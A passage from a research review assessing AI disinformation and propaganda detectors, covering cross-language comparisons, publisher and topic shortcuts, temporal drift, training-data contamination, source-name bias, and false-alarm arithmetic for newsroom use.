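| Three with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The gain was sometimes much larger. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in the same-language test. But Mistral Large did slightly worse on translations with the same kind of prompt. So did Command R+, a model trained on 23 languages, when its prompt contained only a description of the task.

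The gaps between languages remained even when everything was in English, so the models' command of the languages can't be the only cause. The test material also differed: of the 400 same-language pairs for each language, 39% were relevant in English but only 14% in Hungarian and Slovak, perhaps partly because there are fewer fact-checks in those two languages. As in SWARM, a lower share of relevant items lowers the score even if the model is just as good.

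The models' most common mistake, which resembles their errors on propaganda, was to treat two texts on the same subject as if they made the same claim. This happened in about 65% of the wrong answers that Vykopal and colleagues examined. One post said that only nine of 75 vaccinated residents of a retirement home in Graz were still alive. Llama 3.1 70B matched it to a fact-check about the share of hospital patients who had been vaccinated.

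### When two scores are comparable

We can attribute a difference in scores to the languages only if the tests are otherwise alike. The tests need the same share of disinformation, as the Russian and Polish results in SWARM show, or researchers have to use a measure that doesn't depend on that share, such as balanced accuracy.

A fair comparison between languages also requires test articles on similar topics. Among the disinformation articles that Leite and colleagues collected, the keyword "Invasion of Ukraine" applies to 1.1% of the German ones but to an average of 12.5% in Russian, Spanish, Arabic and English. "Conspiracy theory" applies to 2.1% of the Spanish articles and to an average of 11.6% in the other four main languages. A detector that is good at spotting invented stories about the war but poor at spotting conspiracy theories would therefore get different scores in German and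 Spanish, even if it understood both languages equally well. *PolyTruth* found that its classifiers did worse in Romanian than the number of training examples would suggest, and that many of the false Romanian statements made subtle medical claims about Covid-19, which take outside knowledge to recognise as false.

For the comparison to be fair, annotators also have to apply the same standard in every language. If Tonneau and colleagues had kept their first, faulty labels for SWARM's Polish pages, the models would have seemed to miss a lot of Polish propaganda. The type of text also has to match, but the corpus of persuasion techniques in Slavic languages uses different types for different languages.

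The cleanest test gives a model the same articles in several languages, with the same labels. SWARM comes closest because it has each page in its original language and in English, and the large models performed almost equally well on both versions. Researchers could cheaply extend this test to the smaller EU languages by having people translate a few hundred labelled articles into, say, Estonian, Maltese and Slovene. This would show how well a model reads those languages, but not whether it recognises the stories that circulate in them.

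## Do they work on outlets and topics they have not seen?

No publisher in the EUvsDisinfo dataset appears in both classes, so a classifier that could identify each article's publisher could get a perfect score without assessing any claims. In real use, this shortcut fails when disinformation comes from a site that was not in the classifier's training data.

### Recognising the house style

Five outlets, led by Sputnik and RT, published 35% of the dataset's disinformation articles, and another five, led by Reuters and the BBC, published 26% of the trustworthy ones. A classifier can pick up an outlet's habits, such as a fixed way of opening a report or of referring to its own correspondents, even when the outlet's name is missing.

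Leite and colleagues' test doesn't rule this out, because they didn't keep each outlet's articles together when they divided the dataset into ten parts. Sputnik has about 1,700 articles, so each part would contain well over a hundred of them, and a model tested on one part would have trained on most of Sputnik's other articles. Smaller sites can cause the same problem, since disinformation publishers outside the five largest average about six articles each.

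A better test would assign whole publishers, rather than individual articles, to the ten parts, keeping each publisher's editions in different languages together. If mBERT's average macro-F1 stayed near 0.83, the model would have learned something that disinformation outlets have in common. A large fall would mean that much of the score came from recognising particular outlets. The test would have to leave out the languages with the fewest articles, such as Georgian, which has only nine trustworthy ones.

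There seems to be no published test of this kind on the EUvsDisinfo dataset. EUDisinfo doesn't provide one, because Modzelewski and colleagues selected its articles by date and language, and a 2024 article can easily come from an outlet that EUvsDisinfo already covers. Researchers could train a classifier on EUvsDisinfo and test it only on EUDisinfo articles from new outlets, but EUDisinfo is so small that few articles might remain.

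### What happened on American news

Other researchers have held out whole outlets in English-language collections. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) used the 2018 edition of NELA, a large collection of articles from news websites. Each article has the label given to its site by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a volunteer-run website that rates news outlets.

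A RoBERTa classifier that read titles and texts was right 96.9% of the time when articles were split at random, compared with 50% for guessing. When the test articles came from sites it had not trained on, its average accuracy fell to 80.4%. Across five such splits, accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 90% depending on which sites the researchers held out, so a test on one set of new outlets is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

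Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that a model could do well only by memorising which site had which label. On a random split of articles, RoBERTa still reached 95.0%. This shows that the model could have got nearly all of its original score by memorising sites, though not that it did. The fall to 80.4% is better evidence that it relied at least partly on memorising sites.

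RoBERTa tended to do best on new sites that resembled training sites with the same label. The researchers warn that newly created unreliable sites may look different from old ones, which would put real performance at the lower end of the range. The classifier also tended to be right about sports stories and wrong about political news, where detecting disinformation matters most.

Models can also use topics as shortcuts. FakeNewsNet, another collection that Zhou and colleagues examined, takes many of its labels from GossipCop, a defunct site that checked celebrity rumours. A simple program that used only the words in the titles was right about 78% of the time, compared with 81% for a much larger BERT model that also used the articles. The words "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" were among the strongest predictors of the "unreliable" label.

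### Holding out years, topics and kinds of outlet

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) is the broadest test on unfamiliar news. The researchers cleaned the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022, leaving 4.2 million English articles from 488 publishers, and labelled each article "reliable" or "unreliable" based on its publisher's MBFC rating. They also removed duplicates and masked outlets' mentions of themselves, to make outlets harder to recognise.

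For each test, they trained a DeBERTa classifier with one kind of article left out, then scored it on that kind and on articles like those in the training set. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It depends less than F1 on the mix of classes.

| What the classifier had not seen | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on unfamiliar articles |
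|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split, for comparison) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| An event: the Covid-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The least common topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
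| "Questionable sources" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The classifier did no worse on pandemic news, although the word "Covid" never appeared in its training data. Most publishers in that test were familiar from training, and Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that they wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier events. Classifiers also did better on years that shared many publishers with their training year. One trained on 2020 data scored 0.47 on 2021 and 0.45 on 2022, but only 0.34 on 2017, which had fewer of the same publishers.

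Performance fell most when classifiers were tested on a type of publisher absent from their training data. MBFC's "questionable sources" often imitate ordinary news, while conspiracy sites tend to cover their own subjects, so a classifier trained on conspiracy sites was little use for detecting questionable sources. A detector trained on Sputnik and RT could fail in the same way on a cloned newspaper site, though nobody seems to have tested this.

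The classifier had trouble with right-leaning outlets even when it had trained on some of them. The researchers estimated that it correctly labelled 93% of articles from reliable centrist publishers but only 79% of those from reliable right-leaning ones. It would therefore wrongly flag about one in five articles from a reliable right-leaning outlet.

This classifier's performance drops much less on new publishers than RoBERTa's does. Its MCC falls by 0.11, while RoBERTa's falls by about 0.33, from 0.94 on familiar sites to 0.61 on new ones. The RoBERTa figures are estimated from its accuracies, assuming its errors fell equally on both classes. One reason for the smaller drop may be that Verhoeven and colleagues froze almost all of DeBERTa's weights, which leaves less room for memorising. When they trained the same model to name each article's publisher, it did poorly (an MCC of 0.18), so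 recognising publishers can't explain all of its score.

The variety of publishers in the training set also matters. The researchers repeated the publisher test, training on only the most prolific publisher in each MBFC category. The training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles, but the average loss on new publishers rose from about 0.1 to about 0.5. On this evidence, the EUvsDisinfo dataset's long list of publishers should help, while its heavy reliance on Sputnik and RT should hurt.

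None of these scores is high, partly because the labels are crude. The researchers read 157 of the articles and found that only 30 clearly or probably broke journalistic norms, 26 of them from questionable or conspiracy publishers. Even if only half of the sample came from unreliable publishers, about two thirds of those publishers' articles would be unobjectionable. A detector that judged those articles by their content would lose points.

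### Do larger models lose less?

Verhoeven and colleagues didn't run the larger models on each kind of unfamiliar news, so their results can't settle how well those models handle it. On the collection as a whole, Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model given only instructions, reached an MCC of 0.25, well below the trained classifier. On a sample of 28,000 articles, two reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner, scored 0.46 and 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained classifier.

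The models have probably read about most of the 488 publishers in training, so it is unclear what "unseen" would mean for them. Their written reasoning often mentions the reliability of organisations and people that an article quotes. This knowledge is useful, but it means their scores probably overstate how well they would do on outlets and events they know nothing about. To find out, researchers would need to test them on sites that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs.

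### Prompted models and celebrity news

Prompted models may distrust some subjects more than others. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 true entertainment stories and 379 true hard-news stories, all from GossipCop, and asked whether each was real or fake. The models had no search tool and saw only the text.

DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 17.5% of the true entertainment stories and 7.4% of the true hard news stories as fake. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and had similar error rates on both kinds of story. That is a good sign, but a model that labelled every story true would also make no mistakes on true stories, so these results don't show which model is the better detector.

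The gossipy style doesn't seem to be the main cause of the false alarms. Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news, keeping the same claims. DeepSeek's false alarm rate stayed at 10%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. In a sample of 85 errors, the most common reason in the models' explanations was that claims about private life were impossible to verify, followed by distrust of entertainment journalism itself.

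A prompt telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 remaining false alarms, and the model still caught as many false stories as before. The same prompt may make another model worse. In a pilot with GPT-5.2, it corrected only 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

DeepSeek was also inconsistent. Lai resubmitted the 249 stories it had wrongly called fake, using the same prompt and the setting that should make its answers most repeatable, and DeepSeek changed its answer on 94 of them. Because a repeat run alone can change so many verdicts, small differences in results between prompts are hard to interpret.

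European disinformation tests have few stories like a tabloid's accurate report of a celebrity divorce, so a detector that does well on these tests might still flag such a report.

### The name above the article

Showing a model who published an article can change its judgement of the text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,855 news events. For each event, the model had to choose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers sometimes hid the outlets' names, sometimes showed them and sometimes swapped them.

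Most of the models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. Larger models had stronger preferences. Outlet names may also sway models when they judge whether an article is disinformation, though that is a different task from choosing an article.

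The effect also appears with screenshots of news pages. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of six neutral articles and changed only the outlet name at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model that can read images, whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and measured how strongly it favored "yes" over "no". Converted to a probability, the average was more than 99% "yes" for the *New York Times* and about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets closely matched MBFC's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

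The question biases this test because it is about the source, so the outlet's name is a sensible thing to go by. More worryingly, models still rated articles with warning signs in the text, such as missing sources, as credible on average when they appeared under a respected outlet's name. The names of individual authors and appeals to authority within the text didn't override the content in this way. In *EU DisinfoTest*, appeals to authority in the text misled models badly, but the models were judging statements that had no publisher.

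A speaker's stated nationality can also affect a model's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements written by the same models. Agreement was usually above 90% when no source was named. When the researchers attributed statements on the war in Ukraine to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23 points. It rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

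The other models reacted less strongly. None of the attributions was to a Russian, so the study did not test whether a detector of pro-Kremlin stories might flag a Russian journalist's accurate report because of the byline. The same method would make this easy to check.

The models tested in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) were much steadier. Labels such as "written by human" or "written by AI" made almost no difference to how GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments. The labels did affect the 505 human participants, who rated faulty arguments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human and at 2.53 when it named an AI.

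These results are compatible with the others. The label "Written by AI" is weak evidence of whether an argument is sound, and a model can judge the argument by reading it. A news article rarely contains enough evidence to settle whether it is true, so a model without a search tool has little to go on besides the reputation attached to the outlet's name.

### When the outlet is good evidence

People also judge news by where it appears, often rightly. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) point out that there may be too little information about a new claim for anyone to check it, so rating the outlet is a reasonable fallback. Zhou and colleagues describe a practical arrangement in which a list handles known bad sites and a detector handles the rest. By that reasoning, a detector's accuracy on familiar outlets hardly matters, because a lookup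 would do the same job with less computation.

In SWARM, 43% of pages from suspect outlets supported a narrative, compared with about 14% of the other pages. This is a good reason to read the suspect outlets first, but not to label everything they publish as supporting one.

The evidence is strongest for established outlets with stable standards and a certain identity, and weaker when any of these conditions changes. Verhoeven and colleagues found sites whose owners had changed during the six years, so a single rating for the whole period is misleading. Models also have patchy information about less famous outlets. Liao and Cao's high correlation comes from eight well-known outlets, whereas an earlier audit of nine models found a correlation of only about 0.5 with experts' ratings.

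A cloned newspaper site like Doppelgänger's can mislead a model because it carries the name and logo that Liao and Cao's model relied on. Khan and colleagues also warn that deceptive web addresses and account names could exploit models' preferences. A program should therefore check the web address against a list before giving any weight to the outlet's name.

It would also help to judge the text and the outlet separately. If the model has the outlet's name and an editor then discounts the article because of its outlet, the outlet's reputation counts twice. If the model has only the text, and the editor also gets a separate note on the source, the editor can see when the two conflict, as when a respected newspaper makes a mistake or a disreputable site publishes an accurate report.

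New outlets have no reputation to consult, but their credibility can be estimated from their articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a system that rates a website without using its name. Llama 3.3 70B assesses each article for factual accuracy (using Google searches), bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. The system gives recent articles more weight, adds up the results and classifies the site as low, medium or high credibility.

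The system matched MBFC's rating for 55 of 60 sites (92%) when tested on articles published after Llama's release. Thirty of the sites were entirely new. GPT-5.5, asked to rate the same sites from its own knowledge, was right about 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only 60 sites, the system's true accuracy could be between about 82% and 96%. The Google searches may also have found fact-checks of the articles, which would be less common for a site in its first week.

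The system needs enough articles from a site to rate it reliably. In an earlier test, the collection contained only one Fox News article, a neutral one, so the system rated the outlet highly credible, whereas MBFC rated it low. All its mistakes in that test involved sites with fewer than eight articles, and Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight. A fake newspaper page set up to carry one forged story would not have that many.

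## Do they work on news from a later period?

Trained classifiers usually do worse on later news. For prompted models, the published tests are inconclusive. Tests on old articles can overstate a detector's performance on new ones for three reasons. The subjects of disinformation change, so the cues a classifier has learned stop working. The two classes in a dataset may come from different months, so a classifier can tell them apart by date. A large language model's training data may include the articles or the fact-checks that debunked them.

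### Subjects that come and go

Leite and colleagues grouped the most frequent keywords on their disinformation articles into four themes (Covid-19, the West, Russia and Ukraine) and tracked them from 2015 to 2023. Covid-19 stories surged in the months after the pandemic began. From early 2021, as Russia built up its forces along the Ukrainian border, disinformation on all four themes increased. After the full-scale invasion in early 2022, the number of articles fell sharply on every subject except those with the keywords "War in Ukraine" and "Invasion of Ukraine", which came to dominate. Ruohonen, whose data end in early 2021, found that discussion of most countries and regions declined after 2016. Selective monitoring may explain some of these changes, but a classifier trained on the database has to handle them whatever the cause.

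The training data for a classifier built at the end of 2021 would have included many stories about the pandemic and none about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The meaning of familiar words would also have shifted. A report of Russian missiles hitting Kyiv would have seemed bizarre in 2020, but honest newspapers were carrying such reports two years later.

mBERT's macro-F1 of 0.83 on this dataset doesn't measure how well it works on news from a later period. Leite and colleagues balanced their ten parts by language and class but not by date, so a model judging an article from 2020 had usually also trained on articles from 2021 to 2023. In real use, it could train only on earlier articles.

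*The Evolution of Pro-Kremlin Propaganda From a Machine Learning and Linguistics Perspective* (2023) reports a more realistic test on similar material. The researchers had trained BERT and SVM classifiers on news articles and Telegram posts from the start of 2022 to separate pro-Kremlin from pro-Western texts. They then ran the same classifiers on texts from 2023 and traced drops in performance to changes in the narratives, though the subject was still the same war. On American news, the DeBERTa classifier in *Yesterday's News* also did worse on articles from other years, even when the publishers were the same.

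The worst result is in an appendix to the 2025 paper on persuasion prompts. Modzelewski and colleagues trained BERT on about 40,000 texts from ISOT and the two Covid-19 collections, then tested it on articles from 2024 onwards in EUDisinfo and MultiDis. BERT's F1 was 0.485. Flagging every article as disinformation would have scored 0.45, since 29% of them were disinformation. On the same articles, five language models with ordinary prompts had average F1 scores from 0.65 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.81 (GPT-4o Mini).

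The time gap may not be the main reason BERT failed. The new articles also came from different outlets, covered different subjects and had different labellers. BERT might have done just as badly on European articles from 2020.

### Labels that follow the calendar

If a researcher collects false stories from 2016 and true ones from 2018, a classifier could learn to label any article mentioning the 2018 World Cup as true. It would score well on a random split of the same collection but fail on later news.

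Thibault and colleagues looked for this fault with a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They gave it only the number of days between an article's date and the earliest date in the dataset, without any text. For tweets, they used the first three digits of the tweet's ID number, which show roughly when someone posted it. The program then predicted whether each item was true or false. Guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so a much higher score means that the labels can be predicted from the dates alone.

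Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of rumours, had the most extreme problem. Among the collections of longer texts, BanFakeNews, TI-CNN and ISOT failed badly, while MediaEval and Rumors had a milder form of the problem. A few others are also listed as failing in the summary table, including ClaimsKG and FibVID. CoAID passed, although it had failed the same researchers' check for telltale words. The researchers could test only the datasets that include dates, which are a minority.

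ISOT's failure helps explain why BERT's performance fell so sharply on the 2024 articles. ISOT is much larger than CoAID and probably supplied most of the 40,000 training texts, so BERT could easily have learned which events went with which label in 2016 and 2017.

Thibault and colleagues did not check the EUvsDisinfo dataset. It could well have a date problem, because its disinformation articles appeared while a story was circulating, but a rebuttal may cite a years-old credible article as background. Anyone with the articles' dates could check this in an hour or so.

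### What the model has already read

In April 2020, Facebook began removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, which it treated as false. It reversed this policy on 27 May 2021, because the theory that the virus came from a laboratory had begun to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this example to explain why old claims make poor tests. A model that judges the claim today can reason from what people knew in April 2020 or draw on what they learned later, and its accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

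A model can get later information from its training data or from web pages returned by a search. Lu and Setiawan measured these two sources separately on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human verdicts, dates and evidence from the web.

To measure what Qwen3-14B, an open model released in 2025, had absorbed in training, researchers gave it 2,554 claims without evidence and asked whether each was true. Then they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders and asked again. If the model had been judging the claims by their content, hiding the names should have made little difference.

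| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True claims recognised | 42% | 13% |
| False claims recognised | 85% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The accuracy barely changed because 68% of the claims are false. With the names hidden, the model called nearly everything false, which is as accurate as always answering "false", so accuracy alone doesn't show that hiding the names did harm.

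But the test has a weakness, since hiding names also removes information that a model could legitimately use. One of the true claims is that Russia has developed a vaccine against Covid-19. Qwen3-14B rated this true with certainty before the software hid the names, and false with certainty afterward. The software had wrongly labeled Covid-19 as a person, so the new version read that some country had developed a vaccine to fight somebody, which is a reasonable claim to reject.

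Lu and Setiawan tried to separate the two effects with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it can't have seen the outcomes of those stories. Hiding the names made it recognise more of the true claims, 69% instead of 39%. They conclude that most of Qwen's drop comes from recalled outcomes. This is probably right in direction, as Microsoft's phi-4 dropped in the same way. But GPT-2-XL is a poor stand-in for a modern model that doesn't know the outcomes. Even with the names, it was right on only 61% of the claims, fewer than a program that always answers "false". A more capable model without that knowledge might still label more claims false when it sees placeholders. The fall in macro-F1 from 0.64 to 0.50 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of recalled outcomes.

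Lu and Setiawan tested whether this memory can be removed. They condensed Qwen's internal activity on each claim into a short list of numbers, trained a classifier on the list, and measured how much extra information it contained about later events (0 means none). Cutting the list from eight numbers to two reduced this leakage from 0.168 to 0.046 and lowered the macro-F1 only from 0.61 to 0.58. With a single number, leakage fell to 0.029, but the macro-F1 dropped to 0.51. Adding a training penalty for encoding the outcome barely helped. Some leakage always remained, because knowing how events turned out overlaps with knowing whether the claim was true.

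### Evidence from the future

Web pages published after a claim can inflate a model's scores even when its training data does not cover the events. To measure this effect, Lu and Setiawan had to date AVeriTeC's evidence themselves. They found a reliable date for 40% of the pieces of evidence, and nearly one in five of these was later than the claim. They then gave Qwen3-14B either evidence that certainly predated the claim or the best matches from the whole collection.

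| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.031 |
| With no earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.090 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.063 |

Not all of the overall 6.3-point gain comes from hindsight. For more than half of the claims, the researchers found no evidence they could date to before the claim, so the test compared having evidence with having none. The 3.1 points in the first row are closer to the effect of hindsight alone, but they are still an upper limit, because the filter also removed undated pages that may have been old enough.

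The model's accuracy without evidence was 0.753. Evidence from before the claim therefore added about 3 points, and the rest of the collection added another 6. If a system were tested on AVeriTeC in the usual way, about two thirds of its gain from evidence would come from pages that were published after the claim or could not be dated.

The result depends on the dataset. On QuanTemp++, another set of fact-checked claims, accuracy rose by only 0.05 points. Only 4% of its evidence is later than the claims, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same five pieces of evidence either way.

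Both experiments used single claims and fairly small models, so the percentages may not carry over to news articles, but the risk certainly does. A search for a story from the EUvsDisinfo dataset may well return the rebuttal that gave the article its label.

### Articles from after the cutoff

The simplest way to rule out memorization is to test a model on articles published after its knowledge cutoff. Modzelewski and colleagues did this in both their prompting studies. These are the average F1 scores for disinformation.

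| Study | Ordinary prompts, earlier texts | Ordinary prompts, later texts | Added analysis, earlier texts | Added analysis, later texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (2025) | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.803 | 0.838 |
| Malicious intent (2026) | 0.689 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.849 |

In the 2026 study, the models did better on the later texts with every combination of model and prompt, with or without the intent analysis. If memory were helping them, we would expect the opposite. Modzelewski and colleagues write there that "LLMs show greater difficulty with the latter", meaning the later texts, which is wrong as a description of the scores. They may have had in mind the gain from their method, which was slightly smaller on those texts (8% against 9%).

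The earlier and later texts are different kinds of material, so the models aren't necessarily better at unfamiliar news. This table gives the average F1 for each test set in the 2026 study, calculated from the published scores of five models with three ordinary prompts.

| Test set | Material | Before or after September 2024 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | Covid-19 news and posts | Before | 0.55 |
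| ISOT | News articles | Before | 0.67 |
| ECTF | Covid-19 posts | Before | 0.77 |
| EUDisinfo | News articles | Both | 0.75 |
| MALINT | News articles | Both | 0.82 |

The earlier texts include hundreds of social media posts about Covid-19, while the later ones are all articles. Results on CoAID and ECTF, two datasets from the same pandemic, differ by 0.21, about twice the gap of 0.10 between the earlier and later texts. This makes it impossible to attribute the 0.10 gap to time.

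The share of disinformation doesn't explain the rise either. In the 2025 study it falls from 39% in the earlier texts to 29% in the later ones, so the F1 of a program that flagged everything would drop from 0.56 to 0.45. The later articles must have been easier in some other way, perhaps because they are longer or because EUDisinfo's credible articles come from the kind of newsroom that EUvsDisinfo cites.

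### Which articles were really new to the models?

The 2025 study handled the dates well by testing its five models on articles published after their stated training cutoffs. The cutoffs fall between August and December 2023, and the articles date from January 2024 onwards. For the two Llama models, the gap could be as short as a few days.

The models in the 2026 study have stated cutoffs of October 2023 (GPT-4o Mini), December 2023 (Llama 3.3 70B), June 2024 (GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and August 2024 (Gemma 3 27B). Modzelewski and colleagues used September 2024 as the dividing line for all of them, so every article in the later group is new to every model. But the earlier group includes EUDisinfo articles from January to August 2024, which were published after the cutoffs of GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3. This would dilute any advantage from memory for those two models. Modzelewski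 and colleagues don't report how many articles remain in the later group.

The overlapping dates would allow a better test. Articles from January to May 2024 are new to GPT-4o Mini but may be familiar to GPT-4.1 Mini, and articles from late 2024 are new to both. If GPT-4.1 Mini's lead were larger on the first group than on the second, its memory of those articles would be a likely reason. This test would take little work with the team's public data and code.

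An article published after a model's training cutoff may repeat a story from before it. Pro-Kremlin outlets reuse their narratives for years, and EUvsDisinfo's rebuttals often link to earlier cases of the same claim. A model trained on a 2022 rebuttal of the claim that Ukraine staged an attack has a good basis for flagging the 2024 version. This knowledge is useful, and human analysts have it too, but it means a test on new articles doesn't show how well a model would detect a new lie.

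### What a sound test would need

The closest thing to a sound test so far is *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of claims about recent world news. It is designed for monthly updates, which are meant to keep its questions newer than the models it tests. The first edition covers 737 events from November 2025. For each event, the researchers collected evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, and three days after. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims, and human annotators checked them and decided what the evidence could support at each point.

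The right answer can therefore change over time. Three days before the headline, 84% of the claims were too uncertain to judge, compared with 36% on the day itself. Unlike the EUvsDisinfo datasets, this test accepts "ambiguous" as the correct answer for such claims. Macro-F1 is a better measure than accuracy at the first point, because a model that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.30.

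LiveFact also checks whether models rely on memory, using a neater method than hiding names. Xu and colleagues replace real names with invented ones throughout the claim, the background and the evidence, turning "Trump" into "Wannetta", for example. The claim is as easy to check as before, but the model can't recall how the story ended. Their contamination score multiplies the fall in performance by the share of verdicts that change. The score can miss contamination, because a model whose verdicts change equally often from wrong to right and from right to wrong would score zero, however many change.

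LiveFact's main drawback is that o4-mini wrote its claims, so it contains no real disinformation. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) has the same limitation, because a language model writes false versions of fresh news and rewrites them in response to the reasons a detector gives until they are harder to catch. Such tests are good for checking reasoning about new events, but propagandists may write differently from a language model.

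Researchers could combine LiveFact's treatment of time with EUvsDisinfo's real articles:

1. Use the same outlets, languages and subjects in every period, and the same rules for labelling. Keep the share of disinformation constant or report balanced accuracy.
2. Take both classes from the same months, then run the date-only check. Its macro-F1 should be close to 0.5.
3. Train classifiers only on articles from before a given date, and score each following half-year separately. This would show how quickly a detector goes stale and how often it needs retraining.
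4. Divide the articles for language models by each model's own cutoff, leaving a few months' margin. Score new stories separately from new versions of old ones.
5. Save the search results on the day an article appears. Searching later with a date filter isn't enough, because Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study in which search engines still returned pages from after the chosen date.

At its recent pace, EUvsDisinfo adds nearly 800 cases in half a year. That is enough for a reliable score across all languages combined, but not for a separate score in each language.

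Saving the evidence would also show whether false stories usually spread before anyone publishes good evidence against them, a question Lu and Setiawan raise. If they do, a detector that relies on the evidence available at the time will miss many of them, however good the model is.

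## What happens when detectors are used on real news?

The tests so far used collections that researchers had stocked with disinformation or propaganda. Such material is much rarer in a full day's news, which is what a newsroom has to search. Most of a detector's warnings there will probably be wrong, even if the detector is good, because wrongly flagging a small share of the many ordinary articles can produce more false warnings than correct ones.

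### The arithmetic of rare cases

On SWARM, where 18% of the pages supported a Russian propaganda narrative, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.69. With those scores, it wrongly flagged about 99 of the 1,795 other pages, a false-positive rate of 5.5%.

Suppose the same model is run on 10,000 news articles, of which 200 (2%) support a narrative. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. The model would correctly flag 138 of the 200. It would also wrongly flag 5.5% of the other 9,800 articles, or about 540, so only about one flag in five would be right.

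| Share of articles supporting a narrative | Caught, per 10,000 articles | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,242 | 451 | 73% |
| 5% | 345 | 523 | 40% |
| 2% | 138 | 539 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 547 | 6% |

The detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in every row. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.4%, with no loss of recall, for half its flags to be right at a share of 2%.

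The real rate on ordinary news could be lower or higher than 5.5%. Newspapers print many football reports and recipes, which a model would rarely flag, whereas SWARM's pages all came from searches about the narratives. But the researchers asked only one question about each page, the one for the search that found it, while a newsroom watching for all twenty narratives would have to ask twenty questions about every article. If each question wrongly flagged 0.5% of articles, independently of the others, about 10% of articles that should not be flagged would get at least one flag.

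Even so, a detector like this could save a lot of reading. SWARM's coders spent roughly two minutes on each document. At that speed, one person could check the 678 flagged articles in about 23 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take 333. The reader would find 138 articles that support a narrative, compared with about 14 in a random sample of the same size. However, nobody would look at the 62 such articles that the detector missed.

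The reviewer will make mistakes too. SWARM's coders tended to see endorsement where there was none, so a person checking flags may confirm some of the false alarms. A simple precaution is to mix some unflagged articles into the reviewer's queue without marking which are which.

### Correcting a count

Some researchers only want to know how common propaganda is, for example in a search engine's results. Counting flags would badly mislead them. In the example, the model flags 6.8% of the articles, more than three times the true share. If they know the detector's error rates, they can work backwards:

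true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.068 − 0.055) / (0.69 − 0.055), or 2%. When the true share is small, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The 5.5% comes from only about 100 false alarms, so the real rate on SWARM could easily be 4.5% or 6.5%, and the estimate would then be 3.5% or 0.4%. The formula also assumes that the detector has the same error rates on the new material as on the old.

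Tonneau and colleagues point researchers to a sounder method, which Egami and colleagues published in 2023. People label a random sample of the material under study, and researchers use the differences between those labels and the model's to correct the model's total. In a simple version, a researcher could check 200 of the 678 flagged articles and 1,000 of the 9,322 unflagged ones. If 41 of the first group and 7 of the second support a narrative, the estimated total is about 204 articles (139 flagged and 65 unflagged), or 2% of the 10,000. Because 7 is a small count, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 1.5% to 3%, but the estimate does not depend on how well the model did on SWARM. The labelling would take about 40 hours.

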